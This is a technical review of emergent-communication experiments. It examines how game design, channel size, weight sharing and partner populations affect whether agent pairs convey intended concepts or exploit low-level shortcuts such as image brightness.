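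When agents have a private code, the distractors should match the target in everything except the intended concept. *Compositional properties of emergent languages in deep learning* (2020) describes such a game, with pictures of scattered characters. The receiver's target keeps all the spatial relations in the sender's picture, such as one letter being above another, and each distractor breaks at least one of them. The distractors look very similar to the target, so it is hard for the agents to rely on low-level features. It would be safest to also change everything except these relations between the sender's picture and the target, because otherwise the correct candidate might still be the one whose pixels match best.

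### Leaving the target out

In another game that Ben Zion and colleagues analyse, the candidates are one random picture from each category. The receiver has to choose the one in the same category as the sender's picture, rather than find that picture itself.

The best receiver gives each candidate the probability that the target belongs to that candidate's category, given the message. The average penalty is then the receiver's remaining uncertainty about the target's category, so an optimal sender maximises the mutual information between messages and category labels. In the ordinary referential game, the best score does not depend on how much the messages reveal about the category.

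On this task, the brightness pair wins only 50% of rounds because each of its four messages fits one animal and one vehicle. The animal-or-vehicle pair wins every round.

Excluding the sender's own picture from the candidates, however, would give the receiver a clue. If the target were the swan and the vehicle candidate were the white van, the receiver could work out that a candidate in the target's brightness band must be wrong. The brightness pair would then win 62.5% of the time. Ben Zion and colleagues prevent this by drawing each candidate independently of the target picture.

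A pair can still win by memorising. The receiver could learn which symbols of the eight-symbol brightness code meant animals in the training pictures, and the pair would then win every round with those pictures but have to guess on new ones. This is better for the designer than the ordinary game, where a test on new pictures doesn't expose the brightness hash.

*Emergence of hierarchical reference systems in multi-agent communication* (2022) extends the idea to concepts at different levels of generality. The receiver has to find an object that is an instance of the target concept, so the sender sometimes needs to be specific and sometimes should leave details out.

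### Sets of examples

Mu and Goodman used whole sets of pictures. In their game with shapes, the sender saw ten targets that fitted a concept, such as "red triangle" or "blue or rectangle", and ten distractors that did not. The receiver then had to judge whether each of 20 pictures was a target.

Almost any low-level feature can separate one target from one distractor, but far fewer can separate a set of targets from a set of distractors. If a feature is unrelated to the concept, the probability that all ten targets lie on one side of all ten distractors is 2 in 184,756, or about 1 in 92,000. With five of each, it is 1 in 126.

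Mu and Goodman compared three games. In one, the targets were copies of a single picture, as in an ordinary referential game. In the set game, the targets were different pictures, but both agents saw the same ones. In the concept game, the targets were also different pictures, and each agent saw different ones from its partner. They ran all three games on shapes and on photographs of birds, where the concept was a species. The table gives accuracy on new concepts, where guessing would score 50%, and the adjusted mutual information (AMI) between messages and concepts, where 0 is chance.

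| Game | Shapes, accuracy | Shapes, AMI | Birds, accuracy | Birds, AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target, same pictures | 98% | 0.04 | 89% | 0.05 |
| Set of targets, same pictures | 87% | 0.59 | 78% | 0.17 |
| Set of targets, different pictures | 75% | 0.66 | 73% | 0.26 |

With shapes, most of the improvement came from using sets, while the agents still had the same view. With birds, using sets and giving the agents different views helped by similar amounts, and the final score of 0.26 is still low. Images of real species differ in background, pose and lighting, and the agents probably used some of these differences.

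The agents' performance in games they hadn't trained on is better evidence. Pairs trained on single shapes scored 56% on sets and 50% when the two agents also saw different pictures, so their codes were almost useless in these games. Pairs trained on sets with shared pictures scored 90% when the pictures differed. With birds instead of shapes, the two kinds of pairs scored 56% and 75% on different pictures. Training on sets seems to have taught the agents something about the concept even though they could have relied on the shared pixels.

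Larger sets also produced more orderly messages in all four combinations of game and data. Someone still has to decide which pictures belong together, as with different photographs of one kind of thing. These games are therefore more useful for studying how agents communicate concepts than for discovering concepts without supervision.

### Reconstructing the target

A reconstruction game needs no labels or distractors. The penalty is the squared distance between the receiver's output and the input. Using the same message for very different inputs therefore leads to a large penalty, because no single output can be close to all of them.

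Ben Zion and colleagues turn this into a theorem. For a fixed sender, the best receiver answers each message with the average of all the inputs that share it. The remaining penalty is the variance of those inputs, so the average over all messages is:

average penalty = sum over m of P(m) × Var(inputs with message m)

The total variance of the inputs is this quantity plus the variance between the group averages. Reducing the penalty therefore means increasing the part of the variance that the messages explain. If the receiver is unrestricted and the sender can produce at least one semantically consistent protocol, then every optimal protocol is semantically consistent (Theorem 5.2). This means that inputs with the same message vary less than inputs in general.

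The formula is also the objective of k-means clustering, a standard method for sorting data into k groups. Here k is the number of messages. The method alternates between assigning each point to the nearest group centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. Training the agents in turn follows the same two steps. The best sender for a fixed receiver picks the message whose output is closest to the input, and the best receiver for a fixed sender maps each message to the average of the inputs that share it.

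In the earlier example with the numbers from −6 to 6, pairing each number with its negative now gives a loss of 15.2, while pairing neighbours gives only 0.25.

The experiments support the theorem. Ben Zion and colleagues trained pairs on coloured shapes and on handwritten digits. They then had the reconstruction pairs play the referential game by choosing the candidate closest to the receiver's output. Images with the same message varied less than images in random groups of the same sizes, and the last column shows by how much.

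| Data | Training game | Messages used | Picked the target from 41 | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Reconstruction | 307 | 32% | 48% |
| Shapes | Referential | 252 | 62% | 18% |
| Digits | Reconstruction | 2,524 | 88% | 64% |
| Digits | Referential | 402 | 79% | 31% |
| Digits | Referential, distractors always other digits | 287 | 87% | 24% |

Reconstruction gave more consistent messages on both sets. On the shapes, the reconstruction pairs were much less accurate at picking the target. On the digits, they were better even at the referential game, perhaps because they used six times as many messages.

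The digit messages also seemed meaningful to a human. The reconstruction pairs' messages identified the digit almost perfectly, much better than those of the ordinary referential pairs. But there were 2,524 messages for 5,440 test images, or about two images per message, and random pairs of digits would already score 55% on this measure. Messages can also carry more information about the label without being more consistent. The game whose distractors were always other digits improved most over random groups, although its messages showed the *smallest* reduction in variance.

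The pretrained encoder probably favoured reconstruction, because it had learned by reconstructing images and the researchers used its features to measure variance. Ben Zion and colleagues also prove, under further conditions on the receiver, that reconstruction makes inputs with *similar* messages resemble each other. Their test of this was inconclusive, with reconstruction doing slightly better on shapes and slightly worse on digits.

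An earlier paper, *Inductive Bias and Language Expressivity in Emergent Communication* (2020), found that referential games gave more compositional codes and reconstruction games more expressive ones. Ben Zion and colleagues, however, found topographic similarity of 0.34 for reconstruction and 0.09 for the referential game on shapes, and 0.36 for both on digits. Some of the disagreement may come from different uses of the word "reconstruction". Many papers use it for a game where the receiver has to name the exact input and a close guess earns no more than any other wrong one. Ben Zion and colleagues show that this is a referential game with every possible input as a candidate. It rewards any information about the input, so the theorem doesn't apply.

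### When distance is the wrong measure

Reconstruction has the same weakness as semantic consistency, because distance may not reflect differences in meaning. If a fox fills a tenth of a photograph of snow, an error in every background pixel adds nine times as much to the loss as an equal error in every fox pixel, so the agents will describe the snow before they describe the fox.

The brightness code would do very well at reconstruction. Across the eight pictures in the first section, the four bands explain 99% of the variance in average brightness, and the difference between animals and vehicles explains less than 1%. If brightness accounts for most of the distance between pictures, reconstruction will favor the brightness code over the intended concept. The referential game, by contrast, did not favor any code over another with the same message frequencies.

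Measuring distance in a pretrained network's features may help, but those features then determine which concepts matter. Reconstruction is a good choice when the designer already has a distance measure that reflects the concept.

It also can't guarantee that an outsider will understand the messages. Denamganaï describes a natural language autoencoder whose designers initialised it to make implausible claims. It reconstructed activations almost as well as the standard version, but judges rated about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

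### A second task

A designer can keep the referential game and add a second task that needs better features. In *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, Mihai and Hare rotated the sender's picture by a random number of quarter turns and had one of the agents guess the rotation. The idea is that a network has to recognise an object to know which way up it should be. The training loss was the game's loss plus half the loss for the rotation guesses.

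The fair comparison is with the same game without the guessing, where the sender's picture also had noise and random rotations. As before, the average class rank is about 60 for an ideal hash and 7.35 for perfect class naming.

| Version | Picked the target | Same class in top five | Average class rank | Rotation guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second task | 90% | 1.58 | 55.8 | n/a |
| Receiver guesses the rotation | 58% | 1.85 | 48.8 | 80% |
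| Sender guesses the rotation | 72% | 2.05 | 42.9 | 83% |
| Sender guesses, vision network pretrained without labels | 84% | 2.19 | 40.2 | 79% |
| Sender guesses, both agents' pictures altered independently | 53% | 2.22 | 37.2 | 80% |

When the sender guessed the rotation, the average class rank improved by 13 places, about as much as with independent crops and colour changes alone. Success fell to 72%, the same as with the crops and colour changes.

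Mihai and Hare attribute the loss of accuracy to a conflict between the two training losses. The referential game works well when the vision network's features behave like hash codes, but guessing rotations requires more structured features. When they let the receiver-guesses version learn the balance between the losses, it played the game well but couldn't predict rotation, and its messages carried little information about class.

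The receiver's version probably also did worse because the receiver never saw the rotated picture, so the sender had to communicate the rotation, using up to two bits of the message that could have described the object. When the sender guesses the rotation, the second task improves the features without using any of the channel.

A vision network pretrained with SimCLR recovered most of the lost accuracy and still improved the class rank, but a rank of 40 is far from 7.35. The second task gives the sender better features to choose from, but a hash of those features still earns the communication reward. A rotation task may also have shortcuts, such as checking which side of the picture is blue.

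### Communicating a rule

In all of these games except reconstruction, the receiver chooses among pictures or sorts them. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026), the receiver instead had to carry out an instruction. The sender saw a few worked examples of a rule that transforms coloured grids, such as "reflect, then recolour", and sent eight symbols from a vocabulary of 32. The receiver saw only the symbols and a new grid, and had to produce the transformed grid.

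A hash of the examples doesn't help the receiver, which never sees the examples and so can't match the hash to them. The message has to specify what to do with a different input. An arbitrary label for each rule would still work on familiar rules, so Capone tested the agents on new combinations.

Capone had set aside 212 two-step rules, but a check showed that training already included all but six of them in another form. For example, two different sequences of rotations and reflections can have the same result. A designer who tested on these rules would have mistaken memory for composition. Among 300 three-step rules, 100 were new.

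On the new three-step rules, the receiver got the whole grid exactly right 15.8% of the time when the sender learned from reward alone, and 19.1% when the receiver's error passed back through the symbols. A channel of unrestricted numbers reached 19.2%, so using symbols lowered accuracy only slightly. When Capone swapped in messages from other rounds, the receiver almost never produced a correct grid, which shows that it relied on the messages, though it still failed on most of the new rules.

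Changing the task did not eliminate the constant protocol. The 15.8% success rate came from senders trained on single operations first, then pairs, then triples. When reward-trained senders were given all of these at once, they sent nearly the same message for every rule, and success fell to 2.3%. Adding a term that favours messages that depend on the input raised success to 15.0% without staged training.

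More varied messages alone weren't enough. Capone also tried rewarding the agents only for the cells that the rule changes. This doubled the number of names for the 30 basic operations, but half the operations still shared one name, and success on new rules was 1.9%. Across 50 training runs, success had a rank correlation of 0.92 with how reliably the message identified the rule.

Capone couldn't predict which sets of rules would lead to a constant protocol. With another library of 17 operations, the agents never adopted one, and neither the number of operations nor how easily the operations could be confused with one another explained the difference.

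## Constraining the networks and the channel

A designer can restrict the networks or the messages instead of changing the game. The designer hopes that the pair then can't compute an arbitrary function of the picture, can't copy it from one agent to the other, or can't fit it into a message.

### Where the visual features come from

An agent can only hash what its vision network passes on. The table compares the three vision networks from Mihai and Hare's *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, on identical pictures and on independently altered copies. The pretrained network had learned to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. As before, the average class rank is about 60 for an ideal hash and 7.35 for perfect class naming.

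| Vision network | Success, same pictures | Class rank, same pictures | Success, altered copies | Class rank, altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, frozen | 90% | 46 | 48% | 38 |
| Random, frozen | 93% | 52 | 42% | 48 |
| Learned in the game | 94% | 57 | 72% | 42 |

When both agents saw the same pictures, the network trained in the game came closer to a pure hash than any other, even the one with random weights. This was probably because similar pictures are the easiest to confuse. Features that separate them help the agents win more rounds, but they also preserve less of the resemblance between pictures of the same class.

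A simple case shows why random weights are enough for a hash. Suppose each picture is a list of pixel values with the average picture subtracted, and its sign is positive or negative depending on the sum of those values multiplied by random weights. Two pictures whose lists lie at an angle of θ degrees get different signs with probability θ/180. If unrelated pictures are about 90 degrees apart, each sign separates half of all pairs, and 11 such signs make a hash with 2,048 values, enough to win about 97% of rounds against 127 distractors.

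The same calculation suggests why the random network's class rank was 52 rather than 60. Pictures 9 degrees apart differ in any one sign 5% of the time, so the code preserves simple resemblances between pictures of the same class.

The pretrained network had the best class rank, but pretraining brings in human labels indirectly. If the intended concept is an ImageNet category, the designer could use the classifier itself. If it isn't, the features may not preserve it. Even with pretrained features, a rank of 46 is only about a quarter of the way from an ideal hash to perfect class naming.

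Pretraining with SimCLR needs no labels, and it helped slightly in the game where the sender also guessed a rotation. But when Mihai and Hare also gave the agents independently altered copies of each image, a network trained from scratch did slightly better, with a class rank of 37 compared with 39 or 40 for pretrained networks (lower is better). Pretraining probably added little here because SimCLR learns from the same kinds of alteration.

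### A penalty for drifting from the input

Good features at the input don't settle what an agent does with them. In the game that Kouwenhoven and colleagues used, each agent had a trainable layer on top of a frozen vision network, and ordinary training moved the output of that layer away from the network's features. They tried to stop the drift by adding a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = (1 − RSA between sender and receiver) + (1 − RSA between sender and input) + (1 − RSA between receiver and input)

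Each term is zero when two systems rank all pairs of pictures by similarity in the same order. Ranking has no useful gradient, so the researchers used a smooth approximation of sorting.

The term that compares sender and receiver would not be enough alone. Two agents agree perfectly if both preserve the similarities in the input, but also if both replace them with the same arbitrary ones. Ordinary training already leads to arbitrary agreement, and rewarding agreement directly would only encourage the agents to mimic each other. The other two terms matter more because they compare each agent with the input. If both agents rank the similarities between pictures in the same order as in the input, they also agree with each other.

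The penalty stopped the drift and kept all three correlations high, while success on photographs barely changed. Topographic similarity rose, which would normally suggest a better code. But the pairs still told noise images apart more often than chance, and they did no better on Winoground, whose picture pairs differ in who does what to whom. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that closer agreement between the agents may partly explain the result on noise, because the agents' RSA on noise had risen from 0.43 to 0.54.

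There is also a simpler explanation. The penalty doesn't apply to the separate part of the network that turns a representation into a message.

The penalty could even count against a pair that had learned the intended concept, because an agent that represented all animals alike and all vehicles alike would discard most of the similarities in the input. So the penalty suits a designer who wants to keep the agents' vision intact for later use, but it doesn't control what they communicate.

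### How many messages the pair can send

Agents can win large games with a hash because they have many messages to use, so an obvious remedy is to allow fewer. Kottur, Moura and colleagues tested this in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017) with a question-and-answer game. One agent saw an object with a colour, a shape and a style, each with four possible values, giving 64 possible objects. The other agent had to find out two of these attributes, such as colour and shape, by asking two questions. Each question and answer was a single symbol with no preset meaning.

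| Symbols for questions | Symbols for answers | Answering agent remembers the first round | Success on training objects | Success on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers to identify the object. For example, 14 followed by 31 meant a filled red triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1. The pair had memorised a codebook with no entries for new objects.

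With only 12 answer symbols available, the two answers still worked only in combination, so a symbol's meaning changed with the round and the task instead of matching a single attribute value. With four symbols and no memory, the answering agent could no longer tell the first round from the second, so each answer had to make sense by itself. For example, when the question was about colour, symbol 1 always meant blue.

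Kottur and colleagues reduced the vocabulary and removed the memory in the same step, so the experiment does not show which restriction mattered more. The test was also small. All three scores for new objects are multiples of 1/78, which fits 13 objects with six tasks each.

A more important limitation is that the agents received the objects as lists of attributes chosen by the researchers, not as pictures. The restrictions turned a codebook into a code with reusable parts, but those parts could only describe colour, shape and style, because the agents had no brightness or background to communicate.

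Pictures give the agents more choice. Suppose the pair from the first section, which sorts eight pictures into four bands of brightness, may use only two symbols. It can send one for the four darkest pictures and the other for the four brightest, and each message still covers two animals and two vehicles. The pair then has to guess as often as the one that communicates "animal" or "vehicle", and wins the same 79% of rounds. The smaller channel removes the brightness code's advantage without giving one to the intended concept. The same holds for any channel size, because the result by Ben Zion and colleagues about equally frequent messages applies to every finite number of messages.

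If the sender can see the distractors, a small channel may instead lead it to compare pictures. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained agents to pick out one of ten photographs of faces, with all ten visible to both agents. With two symbols, the agents won 19.8% of rounds. The limit was 20%, because two symbols can single out at most two of the ten faces. With ten symbols, they won 76%. By the formula for a hash, a code that describes only the target can't win more than about 65% of such rounds, so the senders must have chosen symbols partly by what set the target apart from the other nine faces.

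Choosing the size is difficult too. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) uses language models as agents and eight objects. The pair needs at least eight messages to tell the objects apart, yet the study describes a channel with exactly eight as a "fragility point", and the agents usually ended up with lookup tables instead of codes with reusable parts. It also cites a 2020 suggestion by Resnick and colleagues that reusable parts emerge within an intermediate range of channel and network sizes. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that too little bandwidth prevents such codes and too much capacity lets the agents memorise. Even within the right range, the reusable parts could describe brightness and background.

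### Length and discreteness

A channel with a small vocabulary can still have a large capacity if messages can be long. Choi and colleagues used only five symbols but allowed up to 20 per message, which gives more than 95 trillion possible messages. They found that larger vocabularies and longer messages helped the agents reach high accuracy but made the messages harder to analyse.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured less drift from the input with larger vocabularies, perhaps because the agents had less need to compress what they saw. Message length made little difference. Shrinking the vocabulary to prevent hashing may therefore make the drift worse.

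Discrete symbols firmly limit how much information a message can carry, whereas a single unrestricted number could in principle carry as much as any string of symbols. But a hash is already discrete, so requiring symbols doesn't make it harder to send.

Mihai and Hare point out that if agents use smooth Gumbel-Softmax values in training and discrete symbols only in testing, they can come to rely on extra information in the smooth values. The straight-through variant avoids this by sending discrete symbols throughout and using the smooth values only to update the weights.

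### Advice to make everything larger

*Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, the largest recent study of these settings, recommends a large channel rather than a small one, with a vocabulary of about 10,000 symbols and messages of about 20 symbols. It also recommends larger networks than usual. The study ran well over a thousand trials with different settings, and the best codes used only about 1,000 of the available symbols. Of eight earlier systems it considered, only one had used more than 70. LSTMs, a kind of network for processing sequences, did much better than the GRUs that many of these experiments use.

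The conflict with Kottur and colleagues comes from a difference in aims. The 2025 study scored each code by training a language model on the messages, training it further on human-language text, and measuring how well it predicted that text. What the model had learned about individual symbols did not carry over to the human language, so only patterns in the sequences could help, and giving every symbol a new meaning would leave the score unchanged. The study's recommendations are useful for producing synthetic text to train language models, but if the messages are meant to be about animals and vehicles, a vocabulary of 10,000 mainly gives the agents more room to use a hash instead.

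### The obverter technique

With the obverter technique, the sender chooses the message that its own network would interpret most accurately. This assumes that the receiver's network works the same way. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) traces the technique to simulations from the 1990s and describes it as a rudimentary form of social reasoning.

Choi and colleagues trained agents that composed messages in this way. Each agent sent and received with a single network that estimated the probability that a message matched a picture. The sender stopped adding symbols once this probability passed 0.95. Because the agents swapped roles every round, each former receiver composed messages with the network it had just updated.

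This procedure encourages mimicry because the receiver learns to respond to whatever function the sender is using, then uses the same function to send its own messages. Nothing in the procedure refers to the intended concept. If an agent's network evaluates pictures by brightness, the message it responds to most strongly will be about brightness.

The training history supports this reading. The same technique led to a colour-only code with randomly paired objects and to a code for colour and shape with the fixed mix, so what the messages were about depended on the game. (Choi and colleagues argue for the technique over reinforcement learning but did not run the two side by side.)

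The technique does prevent an agent from using a signal in one sense and understanding it in another. The pairs that Kondylidis and colleagues studied often did this, and a third agent couldn't understand them. An obverter agent wouldn't choose a message for "red" that it would read as "green". But two agents can each be consistent and still prefer different names, as they did at round 6,940, when the overlap between their names was zero.

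The technique also limits the choice of game. Both agents need the same architecture and must be able to swap roles, as *Developmentally motivated emergence of compositional communication via template transfer* (2019) points out. This excludes the usual referential game, where the sender sees one picture and the receiver sees many.

*Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* (2018) loosens the requirement. Only the sender learns to score how well a message fits a situation and a goal, while the receiver learns in the ordinary way. The sender then chooses among fewer messages, so the receiver gets similar messages in similar situations and can start learning from them. This helps a pair leave a constant protocol, but it doesn't rule out a brightness code, which would be just as consistent.

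### Sharing weights between the agents

Sender and receiver can share some of their weights, for instance by using the same vision network. The case against this is simple. Degenerate agreement requires both agents to compute the same function, and with a shared network they do so from the start, for every function the network computes and on every input. Dessì and colleagues found that sharing roughly doubled success on noise, from 43% to 85%. (The same choice arises when one network selects text for another to classify.)

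With separate weights, the receiver has to learn the sender's function from examples, which should favour functions that are easy to learn. But average brightness is easier to learn than "animal". The agents that Bouchacourt and Baroni studied had separate weights and still reached an RSA of 0.98 with each other. Separate weights make some accidental agreement less likely, particularly on inputs unlike the training pictures, but training can restore the agreement wherever it is rewarded.

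### Sharing weights within one agent

An agent can also use the same weights for sending and receiving, as an obverter agent does. In groups of ten agents, Toquebiau and colleagues measured how this affects conventionality, the probability that two agents would use the same symbol for the same target in the same scene. In one version, every agent sent and received with one set of weights and also learned by imitation, meaning that the receiver trained itself to choose the symbol that the sender had just used. Another version left out the imitation. In a third, half the agents only sent messages and the other half only received them.

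| Agents | Success, everyday scenes | Conventionality, everyday scenes | Success, faces | Conventionality, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both roles, with imitation | 99.6% | 94% | 97% | 83% |
| Both roles, no imitation | 99.1% | 54% | 99% | 68% |
| Separate roles | 97.9% | 2% | 89% | 14% |

With separate roles, each sender had its own code, and the receivers learned all of them even though the networks were small. Imitation raised conventionality on the faces only from 14% to 19%. Agents that both sent and received also learned faster, reaching 95% success on the faces after about 500,000 rounds, compared with 20 million for agents with separate roles.

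This is a good case for sharing weights within an agent if the aim is a common code, but conventionality measures only whether agents use the same symbols, whatever the symbols mean. Ten agents that all sent the brightness band would score 100%. Imitation directly rewards agents for copying each other. In a version where senders ignored the distractors when choosing a symbol, imitation consistently led them to use one symbol for everything, and success fell to chance.

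The researchers found that symbols tended to appear with particular groups of human-labelled attributes. One symbol was often used for smiling, young and blond faces, and another for older men with grey hair. However, the agents received the faces as DINOv2 features, so the visual differences behind these groups were probably available before the game began.

Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *VQEL*, had an agent play the game with itself before it played with a partner, which is the extreme case of sharing. The agent described an object with four symbols from a vocabulary of ten, then read its own message and tried to pick out the object. Each symbol had a learned vector, so the error could pass back through the message during this solo phase.

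Agents playing alone found the target among 100 candidates 82% to 91% of the time on four data sets. When the researchers then froze the sender and trained a partner, the pairs did slightly better, at 85% to 92%. On objects described by lists of attributes, pairs in which both agents kept training after the solo phase reached 86%, while pairs with the same design but no solo phase reached 28%. Playing alone evidently helps agents find a workable code, which pairs often struggle to do.

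These scores aren't evidence that the code is meaningful. The agent reached them before any other agent had to understand its messages, and topographic similarity was only between 0.05 and 0.19. The messages did leave much less uncertainty about the concept than those of ordinary pairs (0.12 compared with 1.04 on the lists of attributes), but a code that gave every object its own arbitrary name would score zero, the best possible value.

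## Training with more than one partner

An agent that always plays with the same partner can come to rely on that partner's habits. Suppose two pairs have learned the intended concept in the animal-or-vehicle game in which the distractor is always of the other kind. Pair 1 uses A for animals and B for vehicles, while pair 2 does the opposite.

| | Receiver 1 | Receiver 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender 1 | 100% | 0% |
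| Sender 2 | 0% | 100% |

When sender 1 sees the swan and sends A, receiver 2 picks the vehicle. It would do better to ignore the message and guess.

A self-play score is the score of agents that trained together, and a cross-play score is the score of agents from different pairs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) defines cross-play for two pairs as the average score of the two crossings, which here is 0%. A large gap between the two scores means that the agents depend on arbitrary conventions.

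Both pairs in this example have learned the concept and differ only in the labels they use. Two pairs that communicate brightness instead would score just as well after swapping partners if they happened to choose the same letters. Changing partners during training directly penalises clashing labels, but its effect on brightness codes depends on what the partners have in common.

### Information and co-adaptation

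*Emergent Communication* specifies exactly how much of a pair's loss comes from the fit between the two agents. Suppose the receiver must name the exact input x after reading the message m. Let p(x) be the frequency of each input, π(m|x) the probability that the sender sends m for x, and ρ(x|m) the probability that the receiver assigns to x after reading m. The loss is the average of −log ρ(x|m).

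For a fixed sender, the best receiver follows Bayes' rule:

ρ\*(x|m) = p(x) π(m|x) / sum over all x′ of p(x′) π(m|x′)

Adding and subtracting log ρ\* splits the loss into two parts:

loss = average of −log ρ\*(x|m) + average of log( ρ\*(x|m) / ρ(x|m) )

The first average, the information part, is the uncertainty about the input that remains after the best possible receiver has read the message. The second, the co-adaptation part, measures how far the actual receiver is from the best one. It is zero when the two receivers match and positive otherwise.

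For example, suppose there are four equally likely inputs, and the sender sends A for two and B for the other two. The information part is 1 bit. If the receiver gives probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 to the two inputs that share a message, instead of 1/2 each, the total loss is 1.21 bits, so the co-adaptation part is 0.21 bits.

Only the sender can reduce the information part, by making its messages less ambiguous. The receiver can reduce the co-adaptation part by learning the code, and the sender can reduce it by choosing messages that this receiver already reads well.

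The appendix of *Emergent Communication* extends the split between an information part and a co-adaptation part to referential games, where the information part is the remaining uncertainty about the target's position among the candidates. Neither part includes the intended concept. If the sender uses a hash that gives every input its own message, the information part falls to zero, and the co-adaptation part does too once the receiver has learned the hash.

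### When the receiver overfits

Both parts can be small on the training inputs but larger on new ones. To see which part was responsible, the researchers trained pairs on 4,000 of the million possible objects with six attributes of ten values each. They then froze each pair and trained a fresh receiver on the sender's messages. The fresh receiver's loss approximates the information part, and any extra loss from the original receiver is the co-adaptation part.

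The information part fell almost to zero on both training and new objects. The co-adaptation part kept shrinking on the training objects but grew on the new ones. The messages identified new objects well enough, but the receiver had learned to interpret them only for the training objects.

The researchers then controlled how much the receiver learned. In one version, they restarted it from scratch after every update to the sender and trained it until its results on separate validation objects stopped improving. In another, they restarted it and trained it for a fixed number of steps. They also trained a receiver continuously with standard methods for limiting overfitting, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights.

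| Receiver's training | Attributes right on new objects | Topographic similarity | Co-adaptation loss on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, as usual | 58% | 0.22 | 4.64 |
| Continuous, with weight decay and no layer normalisation | 87% | 0.30 | 2.12 |
| Restarted, stopped early | 95% | 0.39 | 1.10 |
| Restarted, best fixed number of steps | 95% | 0.42 | 0.97 |

Guessing would get 10% of attributes right. If errors on the six attributes were independent, 58% accuracy per attribute would mean getting the whole object right about 4% of the time, and 95% accuracy would mean getting it right about 74% of the time.

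Receivers trained for fewer than 50 steps per sender update learned too little, and those trained for more than 250 overfitted. The usual continuous training gave results similar to those of the worst overfitted receivers.

The sender should still adapt to the receiver to some extent. When the researchers removed the co-adaptation part from the sender's loss, accuracy on new objects fell by about 15 points. Having to be understood by a receiver that is still learning seems to push the sender towards regular codes, but this pressure disappears once the receiver has memorised the training objects.

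The benefit carried over to referential games with photographs, mainly when training data were scarce. With 1% of the usual training photographs, early stopping raised accuracy on new photographs from 39% to 69% for celebrity faces and from 51% to 64% for ImageNet. With all the training photographs, the gains were only two or three percentage points. A receiver that overfits less will also decode a hash better, so these results don't show that the messages became more meaningful.

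### Populations and partitions

The most obvious way to prevent an agent from adapting to one partner is to train it with several. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) describes the usual set-up, in which each training step pairs a random sender with a random receiver, and neither has any information about its partner's identity.

Training with more than one partner rules out opposite codes, because a receiver that receives A for animals from one sender and A for vehicles from another can only guess which is meant. But the senders don't have to use the same code. One can use A and B while another uses C and D, and every receiver can learn all four symbols.

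Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, show why adding agents changes little. The best receiver treats all the senders it hears as one sender that mixes their codes. If every sender plays with every receiver, all receivers have the same optimum, and the population maximises the same function as a single pair, regardless of its size. This fits the earlier experiments reviewed in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, where larger populations brought little or no improvement.

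One remedy is to partition the population so that each receiver trains only with its own sender, but each sender also earns rewards when other agents' receivers understand it. A sender that uses messages C and D fails with a receiver whose own sender uses A and B, so the rewards push the senders toward a shared code.

Michel and colleagues tested this with 20 sender-receiver pairs in a ring, where each trained only with its two neighbours. They then measured success between agents that had never trained together.

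| Data | Partners | Usual training | Partitioned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Familiar | 97% | 99.8% |
| Photographs | New | 5% | 96% |
| Lists of attributes | Familiar | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Lists of attributes | New | 8% | 40% |

With the usual training on photographs, success with new partners rose at first but fell after about ten passes through the data as the agents overfitted to their neighbours. In another population, even a little co-adaptation made the codes less orderly, and topographic similarity dropped when receivers trained with other agents' senders just a tenth of the time.

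Partitioning is the most effective of these changes at producing a common code, but it doesn't favour any particular code. All the agents also saw the photographs through the same frozen vision network, so any hash of its features was available to them all.

With the eight pictures from the first section and random distractors, a population that shares the four brightness bands earns more than one that shares only "animal" and "vehicle", as with single pairs.

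### Replacing the receiver

A designer can regularly replace the sender's partner instead of adding more. Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, compared keeping one receiver for all 300,000 updates with switching to an untrained receiver every 6,000 updates, for 50 receivers in all. Each object had one of eight colours and one of four shapes. The sender described the target in two symbols, and the receiver tried to pick it from five candidates.

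Both versions reached about 97% success. Topographic similarity rose to 0.59 with replacement and fell to 0.51 without it, averaged over 1,000 runs. New receivers also learned the code faster if the sender had been through many replacements.

The likely reason is that regular codes are easier to teach. When Li and Bowling taught artificial codes to new receivers, the receivers learned a code with one symbol for colour and one for shape much faster than a scrambled version of it.

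Surprisingly, a larger group weakened the effect. With ten receivers replaced at different times, topographic similarity stayed around 0.56, but replacing all ten at once brought it back to 0.59. The sender's reward was the average over its receivers, so one new receiver among ten probably had little influence on that reward. By contrast, the early-stopping method described above replaces the receiver after every update.

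Li and Bowling gave the agents colour and shape directly, so a code that was easy to learn had to describe those attributes. With photographs, a newcomer would probably learn a code based on brightness more easily than one based on categories, so replacing agents may move the code further from the intended concept.

### Partners with different vision networks

Partners that process pictures differently should have fewer accidental features in common. Mahaut and colleagues trained seven frozen vision networks together, each as both a sender and a receiver. The 49 pairings averaged 98% success with messages of 64 numbers. The senders also learned to send similar messages for the same picture, unlike senders from separately trained pairs.

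The researchers then froze all the agents and trained a new network to communicate with them. With 16-number messages, newcomers to a population reached 96% as receivers and 95% as senders, compared with 94% and 88% for newcomers to a single pair. Neither kind of newcomer learned clearly faster, so training with many partners made the code only slightly easier for a newcomer to learn.

Training in a population did not make the code better at describing new things. On categories unlike those in training, pairs with different networks succeeded 82% of the time and the population succeeded 72% of the time, with large variation in both.

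The noise test provides little evidence in favour of populations either. The population performed at chance on noise, but so did all the separately trained pairs, including those whose two agents had the same vision network. Since the pairs got this result without varied partners, the pretrained networks are a more likely explanation than partner variety.

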